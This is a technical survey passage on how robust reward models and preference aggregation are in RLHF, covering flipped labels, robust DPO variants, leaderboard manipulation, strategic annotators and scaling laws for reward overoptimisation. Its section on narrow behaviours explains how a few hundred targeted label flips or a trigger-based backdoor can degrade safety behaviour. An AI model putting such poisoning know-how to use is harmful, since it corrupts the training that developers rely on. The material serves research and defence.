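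Wu trained two reward models of different sizes on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Randomly flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, while the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips. Wu then used the models trained on flipped labels for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 64, and used the model trained on the original labels as the gold reward. The gain in gold reward shrank as the share of flips rose and disappeared at 50%, but proxy scores still increased with n for every model trained on flipped labels.

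The network trained with 50% of labels flipped still gave answers different scores, although such labels carry no information and the linear theory would predict equal scores. It tended to favour longer answers, with a correlation of 0.39 between length and score, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. Optimising against such a model may therefore lengthen answers instead of leaving the base policy unchanged.

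Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. In a linear model with fixed features, one would expect the reverse, because large-margin pairs tend to have larger feature differences and so move the fitted weights further. The worst set of flips evidently depends on how the network learns, so a tolerance worked out for a linear model may not apply to it.

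### Limiting the influence of a flipped label

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, where π is the model in training, π_ref is the base policy and β is a constant. If g is the recorded winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss is −log σ(g), the same logistic loss as before. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−g), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label.

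A pair's weight can't exceed 1, but it is largest where the model is most confident that the label is wrong. A redescending method would give such a pair almost no weight. Fujisawa and colleagues calculated influence functions for DPO and four variants and concluded that none redescends. For one variant, IPO, they found that the influence is unbounded. C-DPO and R-DPO correct for an assumed rate of flipped labels, which lowers or raises the limiting weight but doesn't bring it to zero.

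They place the fourth variant, Dr. DPO, in the same group, with the same non-zero limit as DPO. This looks doubtful, because differentiating the loss they print for it gives a weight proportional to σ(g)^(1/β′)·σ(−g), where β′ is a positive constant, and this weight falls to zero as g becomes very negative.

Their own method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence implicit in the DPO loss with a more robust measure of distance. The weight on a flipped pair becomes σ(g)^γ·σ(−g), where γ sets how strongly the method discounts labels that look implausible:

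| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Weight in DPO | Weight in Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Hölder-DPO thus gives most weight to pairs the model is unsure about. It resists flipped labels on clear pairs well, but is much less resistant to flipped labels on close pairs, which did most of the damage in Wu's experiment. An influence function describes only the effect of tiny contamination, so experiments are needed to measure how the method behaves at 40% contamination.

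In the main controlled test, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews and flipped 10% to 40% of 10,000 preference pairs. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of pairs flipped, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time when the model was trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2%.

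The method also estimates the share of wrong labels. The estimate relies on a *tail-contamination assumption*, which is that the true preference model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for the film reviews because the experimenters had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. It conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model for close pairs, because in that model an answer one point worse wins 27% of honest comparisons.

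The estimates were accurate when up to 20% of the labels were flipped, but levelled off beyond that. With 40% flipped, γ = 2 gave an estimate of 24% and γ = 8 gave 44%. Using the default γ = 2, Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise. That figure probably includes both errors and honest disagreement. Removing the pairs the filter flagged still improved every method they tried, including ordinary DPO.

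### How the guaranteed error grows

Mandal and colleagues prove guarantees for learning a policy from a fixed, partly corrupted dataset. Their method fits the reward to the share 1 − ε of pairs that it explains best, and then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for the reward models that remain plausible. The guaranteed loss, compared with the best policy, depends on how well the data cover the feature space:

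- If the pairs vary in every direction, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε.
- Under two weaker conditions, which mainly concern the directions the best policy uses, it grows as √ε or as ε^(1/4).

For 1% corruption, these rates give 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by factors that can be large. Under the weakest guarantee, halving the loss takes a sixteenfold reduction in corruption. The guarantee for full coverage holds only when ε is at most a fifth of a number measuring variation in the least-covered direction, although the method may still work above that limit. All of these results assume a linear reward and a known bound on ε.

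More data does not remove the error if a constant share of it is bad. Bukharin and colleagues' 2024 method gives each pair its own correction term and penalises the corrections so that most of them are zero. Their bound on the squared error of the reward is proportional to

(number of corrupted labels + number of reward parameters) / number of pairs

The second part vanishes as the dataset grows. The first stays at ε unless corrupted labels become rarer as a share of the data.

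### Narrow behaviours break first

Chosen flips can do serious damage at much lower rates than these experiments with random noise suggest. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons after flipping up to 5% of the labels, either at random or by choosing pairs that bore strongly on safety. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. For a model with one billion parameters, the results in per cent were:

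| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Corrupting about 500 chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by nine points, while corrupting 5,000 random ones had no measurable effect. The chat score showed no sign of the attack. Even at 5% corruption, the model preferred the safer answer well over half the time, which is better than random guessing.

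Earlier studies reported similar rates. According to *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), several from 2023 and 2024 showed that poisoning 1–5% of the training data can steer a model's behaviour. Some of these attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Changing everything a model does seems to take far more corrupted data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study how many pairs an adversary must add to impose a complete target policy. The number they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this number as necessary, which the theorems do not establish. The paper's only lower bound for a dataset that already contains honest pairs concerns DPO, and it subtracts the number of honest pairs, so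 it is uninformative for a large dataset. A whole-policy attack may need a large poisoned set, but the paper does not prove this.

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips needed to make training produce a target policy, in a simplified version of DPO with fixed features. The flips must cancel the honest data's pull away from that policy. Each flip contributes only a limited amount, so the number needed is at least the total pull divided by the most that one flip can contribute. If the honest dataset doubles in size without changing in character, the total pull roughly doubles too, so reaching a fixed target requires flipping at least a roughly constant share of the data.

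For the same reason, narrow attacks require few corrupted pairs. If the target differs from the honest policy only in how it treats one kind of request, only pairs that involve such requests provide evidence against it. Suppose these are 1% of 100,000 pairs and behave like the one-feature example above. Flipping 30% of them, which is 300 pairs or 0.3% of the dataset, brings the relevant weight to zero. For a backdoor, the honest data may contain no pair with the trigger, so no honest pair directly contradicts the poisoned ones.

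A reward model therefore has at least two kinds of breakdown point. The *global* breakdown point is the share of training data that must be corrupted to make the model's scores no better than chance over all the prompts it is meant for. A *local* breakdown point is the share that must be corrupted to do this on a particular set of prompts. If a fraction q of the training pairs is relevant to those prompts, and corrupting a share s of those pairs is enough, the local breakdown point is q × s. This can be close to zero even when the global breakdown point is tens of per cent. A developer who cares about rare but dangerous requests should therefore count the honest pairs that cover them, since the size of the whole dataset gives little protection.

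### Clean data with gaps

A reward model can be wrong where it has no data, even if all its training labels are clean. If no training pair differs in some feature, that feature's entry in every x is zero, so its weight drops out of the likelihood and any value fits equally well. In a neural network, the score then depends on how the network generalises from other examples.

The 2024 bound from Bukharin and colleagues measures error only in directions that the training pairs cover, so a reward model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong in other directions. Mandal and colleagues have to assume that the data cover at least the directions the best policy needs. Nothing confines an optimiser searching for high scores to the directions the data cover.

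## How many corrupted votes a preference aggregator tolerates

Suppose 1,000 people choose between two answers, and 600 prefer A while 400 prefer B. An adversary who flips 100 of A's votes produces a tie. An adversary who can only add false votes for B needs 200. If the honest vote were 510 to 490, ten flips or 20 additions would produce a tie.

The number of corrupted votes a majority vote tolerates depends on the winner's lead, whereas the median of a list of scores has the same breakdown point whatever the scores are. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) shows that a lead of Δ votes withstands Δ − 1 added votes, or ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 flipped ones, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A unanimous vote can therefore survive having just under half its votes flipped, but a single flip can overturn a lead of one vote.

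A preference aggregator usually ranks more than two options, for example ten answers or a hundred chatbots. The same rules can also combine the scores of several reward models. With more than two options, an adversary can do partial damage, such as swapping two neighbours in the ranking, so anyone reporting a tolerance has to state how much change counts as failure.

### The Kemeny ranking

One natural way to combine voters' rankings is to choose the ranking with the smallest average distance from them, called the *Kemeny ranking*. The distance d between two rankings is the share of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders, so it is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for exact opposites. The Kemeny ranking is a kind of median, and with two options it is the majority's choice.

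Goibert and colleagues bound its breakdown function, the smallest corruption that moves the result by a distance of at least δ. Write σ* for the honest Kemeny ranking and D(σ) for the average distance between a ranking σ and the voters' rankings. The upper bound is

ε⁺(δ) = min over σ, max over ν of [D(σ) − D(ν)] / [d(σ*, σ) − d(σ*, ν)]

where σ runs over the rankings at least δ away from σ*, and ν over those closer than δ. The bound comes from a simple attack, in which some of the voters who submitted σ* submit its exact reverse instead. This helps every ranking in proportion to its distance from σ*. The numerator is how much worse σ fits the honest votes than its rival ν, and the denominator is how much more the attack helps σ. The adversary aims for whichever distant ranking is cheapest to reach. The bound applies only if enough voters submitted σ* to supply the attack.

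The lower bound allows for any attack:

ε⁻(δ) = min over σ, max over ν of [D(σ) − D(ν)] / max over τ of [d(τ, σ) − d(τ, ν)]

Here ν can be any ranking other than σ, and the denominator is the largest difference that any one ballot τ can make between ν and σ.

For the vote of 600 to 400, both formulas give 0.2, although replacing 10% of the votes is enough for a tie. In these theorems, ε therefore counts each replaced vote twice, once as removed and once as added, so the share of voters whose votes are replaced is ε/2.

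In an example with four items, Goibert and colleagues found that a change of less than 5% could reverse more than half of the six pairs. By the count just described, that is less than 2.5% of the voters. The example uses one distribution chosen as an illustration, and others behave very differently. If voters are almost indifferent among all the rankings, a tiny change can reverse the result, but if nearly all of them submit the same ranking, only a large attack can change it.

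Most real cases probably lie between these, with voters agreeing on some pairs and not on others. Suppose 51% of voters rank four items A, B, C, D and the other 49% rank them B, A, C, D. Changing slightly more than 1% of the votes puts B first. Moving C above A requires changing about half the votes, because every honest voter prefers A to C. A single number for this electorate would be misleading, and the breakdown function is useful because it gives both thresholds.

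### Allowing ties

Goibert and colleagues suggest handling close pairs by allowing ties in the output. A *bucket ranking* of the four items above would put A and B together in first place, followed by C and then D. Their method starts from an ordinary ranking and repeatedly merges items that the voters hardly distinguish. In their experiments, this improved robustness over the Kemeny ranking without losing precision.

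Part of the improvement comes from how they measure damage. If the adversary turns an honest tie between A and B into a win for B, their distance between the two results is zero. But turning a clear win into a tie counts as much as reversing the win. This makes sense if a tie means that either order is acceptable. It also means that a rule which always declares all the items tied never breaks down, like the estimator that always returns zero. Robustness figures for rankings with ties therefore need a second figure for how much the ranking still distinguishes between items.

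### Borda and Copeland

Nobody knows a fast way to compute the Kemeny ranking of many items, so people often use simpler rules. The *Borda* rule orders items by their average position in the voters' rankings. The *Copeland* rule compares every pair of items by majority vote and scores each item by its wins minus its losses.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst et al., 2026) derives a guaranteed tolerance for both Borda and Copeland. Each ballot becomes a vector, which contains the position of each item for Borda and a 0 or 1 for each pair of items for Copeland. The rule averages these vectors and derives a ranking from the average. Let r be the distance the average can move before the ranking changes, and L the greatest possible length (norm) of a ballot vector. Replacing a share ε of the ballots moves the average by at most 2εL, so the ranking cannot change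 while ε is below r/(2L).

For a given level of agreement among voters, the guaranteed tolerance for corrupted votes shrinks as the number of items, n, grows. It is proportional to 1/n for Copeland and roughly to 1/n^(3/2) for Borda, so having ten times as many items reduces it to a tenth for Copeland and about a thirtieth for Borda.

These are lower bounds, and for Copeland the shrinkage comes from the method of proof. The bound allows a corrupted ballot to spend its whole length on one pair, when in fact one ballot can change one pair by only one vote. The simplest check is a unanimous electorate, for which the exact tolerance is easy to work out:

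| Items | Copeland, guaranteed | Copeland, exact | Borda, guaranteed | Borda, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5% | 50% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 50% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 50% | 0.06% | 1% |

Copeland's breakdown point is exactly 50%, because the ranking can't change until some pairwise majority does. Borda's is 1/n, where n is the number of items. If every honest voter ranks A just above B, A's average position is better by one place. A corrupted ballot that ranks B first and A last puts B ahead by n − 1 places, so it cancels n − 1 honest ballots. With many items, Borda is therefore fragile even when the honest voters are unanimous.

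Le Caillec and colleagues also ran simulations with 3,000 voters and seven items. They drew the honest rankings from a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor with every pair it reverses from a central ranking. With their factor of 0.6, neighbouring items are in the right order on 62.5% of honest ballots. Copeland's guarantee is then 1.4%, although a direct count shows that no pairwise majority can change until 12.5% of the ballots are corrupted. Copeland and Borda both withstood far more corruption than their guarantees. But the corrupted voters all submitted the exact reverse of the central ranking, which is a weak attack on Borda. A ballot that puts the lower of two neighbours first and the higher one last does six times as much to swap them as a reversed ballot.

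Borda count matters for reward models because standard RLHF uses it without anyone choosing it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result that fitting one reward model to comparisons from people who disagree implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count. An annotator who wants B to score above A can then also help B by marking A down against every other answer.

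### Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It ranks the chatbots by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who can only remove votes, and looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the top-ranked chatbot.

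Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so Huang and colleagues take a pair of models and use the influence function to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between their scores. They remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, then refit the scores exactly. Starting with the closest pairs saves time. The search can miss a set that would change the ranking, because the influence calculation is an approximation. If it finds one, the exact refit proves that the ranking changes.

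Removing just two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top of the ranking. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets strongly affect the ranking because, as in DPO, each comparison is weighted by the probability that the fitted scores give to the opposite result.

| Data | Removed to change the leader | Share |
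|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions, expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The share of votes needed to change the top model on Chatbot Arena is alarmingly small, but the resulting error is mild. The two models are versions of GPT-4 with almost the same score, so somebody who picks the wrong one loses very little. Any rule that has to name a single winner will be fragile when two candidates are nearly tied, however well it handles everything else. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were most sensitive where the gaps between scores were small. Nothing in the study suggests that a handful of votes could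 put the 43rd model first, which would be much worse.

They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were probably further apart than two releases of GPT-4.

Publishing margins of error partly helps with near-ties. Chatbot Arena also reports ranks based on confidence intervals, so models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one model ranked first alone by this method, but no longer did after they removed a small share of the votes.

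### Publishing a tolerance with each claim

Khosravi and Huo propose that a leaderboard should print a number, the *corruption tolerance*, beside every comparison. Each comparison would then mean that model A is better than model B unless more than that many of the votes were corrupt. The number has to be correct whenever somebody reads it, even if the attacker watches the leaderboard and attacks in a burst when a race is close.

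The calculation starts with an imaginary gambler who has one unit of money and bets on A before every vote. With a bet of size λ, the gambler's wealth after t votes is

K = product over the t votes of (1 + λ(W − 1/2))

where W is 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 1/2 for a tie. With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If A is really no better than B, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. Great wealth is therefore evidence for A.

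A corrupt vote that adds a forged win multiplies the wealth by 1.1. One that turns a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, which multiplies the wealth by about 1.22. These votes add log(1 + λ/2) and log((2 + λ)/(2 − λ)) to the log wealth, and the second amount is about twice the first.

The tolerance is then the number of times one can divide the wealth by that factor and still have at least 20 left:

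tolerance = (log K − log 20) / cost per corrupt vote, rounded down

For the vote of 600 to 400, the wealth is about 3.4 million, and the certificate that A is better withstands 126 forged votes or 60 flipped ones. A's majority among these 1,000 votes withstands 199 forged or 99 flipped. The certificate withstands fewer because it is about what voters in general prefer, so it has to allow for the possibility that part of A's lead was luck. Khosravi and Huo average over 14 bet sizes because the best size depends on the true margin, which nobody knows in advance.

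If A wins a share 1/2 + δ of the honest votes, each additional honest vote lets the claim that A is preferred withstand nearly 2δ more forged votes, or δ more flipped ones. At 60%, this is about one more forged vote for every five honest ones. For independent votes without ties, provably no valid method can do substantially better.

A guarantee that holds against forged votes can fail against altered ones. A forger adds votes without knowing how the next honest person will vote, whereas someone who sees a vote before changing it, such as a dishonest annotator, can alter only the losses. Khosravi and Huo simulated 5,000 votes between equal models and let an attacker turn the first 20 losses into wins. The certificate for forged votes was then wrong in 94% of runs, while the error rate of the certificate for altered votes stayed below its 5% limit.

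The method was applied to 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Among the twenty pairs of models with the most votes, the most robust result was that Llama-3-70B beats the smaller Llama-3-8B. Based on 14,858 votes, it withstood 2,056 forged votes or 1,009 flipped ones. Three of the twenty pairs had no certificate even assuming every vote was honest, because their leads of 69 to 146 votes could have arisen by chance.

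A leaderboard makes thousands of claims at once, and some will be wrong by chance unless each must pass a stricter test. Tested on its own, the claim that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 53 forged votes. When Khosravi and Huo required all the claims about 129 models to hold simultaneously, they could no longer certify that one, and only 613 of the 3,926 ordered pairs with recent votes remained certified.

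In one simulated attack, 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places. An attack of that size would overturn a close lead but not a clear one. An attacker can also try to destroy a true certificate. Each flipped win lowers the tolerance to flipped votes by exactly one, so removing a certificate takes about as many votes as the tolerance.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody knows how many votes are corrupt. A tolerance of 2,000 is reassuring if the site can rule out 2,000 fake votes on that pair. Otherwise, readers learn only how large an attack they should worry about. Still, most robust methods for data that arrive one vote at a time are worse in this respect, because they require someone to fix the rate of corruption in advance.

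### Annotators who misreport for their own benefit

So far the corrupt votes have come from an adversary who wants the wrong result. Annotators may also misreport to get a result that suits them. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this case with k annotators, who each label their own set of comparisons and have their own reward function. The developer wants the policy with the highest *welfare*, the average reward across annotators.

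A small example from their proofs shows how an annotator can gain by misreporting preferences. Answers have two features. Annotator 1 cares only about the first and annotator 2 only about the second. Answer A has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). If both annotators are honest, their weights sum to (1, 1), and A wins by 1 to 0.75. If annotator 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature, reporting weights (1, −1), the sum becomes (1, 0) and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. This raises annotator 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers average welfare from 0.5 to 0.375.

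Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing method, a single strategic annotator among k can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A voting theorem from the 1970s shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose there are k annotators and the rule follows one who slightly prefers X to Y, while everybody else values Y highly and X not at all. The rule picks X, and the group gets about 1/k of the welfare it could have had. Choosing between two fixed answers is no better, since both may be worthless. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible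 welfare, however much data it has.

Their own method, the *pessimistic median*, gives up a little strategyproofness to avoid this. It fits a separate linear reward model to each annotator's labels and puts a margin of error around each model's weights. It then takes the median across annotators, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights within those margins. Finally, it chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over the resulting set of medians is highest.

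With n comparisons per annotator and d features, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting is of the order of

κ · √(d/n)

where κ is larger when the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the incentive to lie. The welfare lost is at most of the order of √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), leaving out logarithms and a factor for coverage. The first part falls as more annotators join, because the median of many people's weights comes close to their mean. The second part *rises* with k, so the number of comparisons per person has to grow faster than the square of the number of people. With 100 annotators and ten features, k·√(d/n) only falls to 1 at 100,000 comparisons each. That is a bound, and the method may do much better in practice.

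The 1/k limit doesn't apply to these results because they also assume that the policies can reach every combination of average features within a box. Each feature can then be voted on separately along a line, where taking the median is known to be strategyproof. The example above violates this assumption because it offers only two answers. Real text probably violates it too, because an answer can't be both very short and very detailed.

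Resistance to manipulation is a different property from a high breakdown point. A rule that always follows one annotator is strategyproof, but an adversary who controls that annotator controls the result, so its breakdown point is 1/k. The Copeland rule can tolerate nearly half the votes being corrupted when annotators agree, but an annotator may still gain by misreporting when the vote is close.

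The median of a single score has both properties. In the earlier example, five people score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale of 0 to 10. The person who gave it 7 can raise the mean from 5.4 to 6 by reporting 10, but can't raise the median. If the scores were only 4, 5, 6 and 7, the same person could lower the median from 5.5 to 4.5 by reporting 0, but still couldn't raise it. Strategyproofness doesn't rule out lowering the median this way, because someone who wants a higher result has no reason to do it. A saboteur does, so limiting the damage requires a bound that holds regardless of motive, such as a breakdown point.

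## Where the true reward peaks and falls in experiments

Researchers measure how much optimisation a fixed reward model can withstand by increasing the optimisation pressure in steps and recording both proxy and gold reward. In many experiments gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, but in some it never falls, and in others it falls from the start.

### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF, as their gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.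 They set the base policy's average reward to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

Gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the base policy. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas describe the curves well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying many forms, and they warn that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted gold reward well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

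They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watches only the proxy reward therefore cannot tell when the true reward has peaked.

### Peak and break-even budgets

The *peak budget* is the amount of optimisation at which gold reward is highest. The *break-even budget* is the amount at which gold reward has fallen back to the base policy's level. Both follow from the formulas. The peak is where the slope of R is zero, and break-even is where the bracket is zero:

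| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of R | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·log d |
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| d at break-even | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| Break-even KL divided by peak KL | 4 | e², about 7.4 |

Suppose best-of-n has a = 0.6 and b = 0.15 (invented values):

| KL (nats) | n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
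| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 147 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 4 nats and falls back to its starting level at 16. Each extra nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7, so reaching 16 nats takes about 24 million draws per question. Nobody is likely to draw that many, and best-of-n with this reward model would waste computing power long before it did any net harm. Going somewhat past the peak also loses little, since at 8 nats, or about 8,100 draws, the policy keeps 83% of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning offers less protection against over-optimisation, because a longer training run can move a policy many nats further with little extra computation.

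Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments reached 10 nats, so they covered the break-even point only for reward models that peaked below 2.5 nats. For the others, break-even is an extrapolation. The peak budget for reinforcement learning is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. Raising a/b by 10%, from 2 to 2.2, moves the peak from 7.4 to 11 nats, an increase of about 49%. The same change moves the best-of-n peak by only 21%.

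### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. The coefficient b fell smoothly for both methods as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size, so a lower b alone made the peak higher and later. They interpreted b as mostly measuring extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

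More training data also raised the gold reward and delayed the fall, but a and b did not change with the amount of data in any clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not help, while four times as much new data helped a lot.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

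Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The methods look much more similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning has a lower gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but it later reaches a higher peak.

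Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance from the initial policy, much as early stopping would, but did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training a new reward model along the way should help more. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and a and b stay the same. If distances add up, the formula becomes

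R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The peak then lies k times as far away and is k times as high. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-written one.

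This win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and KL grew. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the fall, so long answers can't fully explain it. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined.

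Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The first formula puts break-even at 7.4 times the KL at the peak and the second puts it at 4 times, so a good fit around the peak is weak evidence of where break-even lies.

### More comparisons allow more optimisation, slowly

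The missing piece in the 2022 work was a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. The policy sees the results of M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a base policy that ignores reward. Its average gain then satisfies

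gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. To get the limit from K, it uses a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity f:

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under the base policy)

For any t > 0, let f be t times the amount by which an answer's gold reward exceeds the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the last term is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

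The limit from M follows from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers compared. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the formula above.

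Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, then choose the highest-ranked answers that the KL budget allows. For large budgets, the gain has the same form as the limit, with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The first logarithm is about half the second when M is large, so the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of about √2.

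This implies that the KL budget should grow like log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information that the policy can use. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M according to the upper bound and to √M according to the construction. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify between three and ten times as many draws. The gain grows very slowly. If every compared answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

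This theory explains why gains stop, but not why gold reward falls. Its proxy is the best estimate of gold reward given the data, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, and more optimisation can't lower gold reward. The falls in the experiments must come from reward models that estimate less well, or from features the model leaves out. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, and heavy tails would break its bound.

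To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding new prompts as the dataset grew. On 128 other prompts they drew 8,192 answers each, tried many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward. They then fitted a straight line in √log M to these peaks and compared it with other functions. R² is the share of variation that a fit explains:

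| Function of M, smallest proxy, clean labels | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √log M from log M much less well, because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range. The difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

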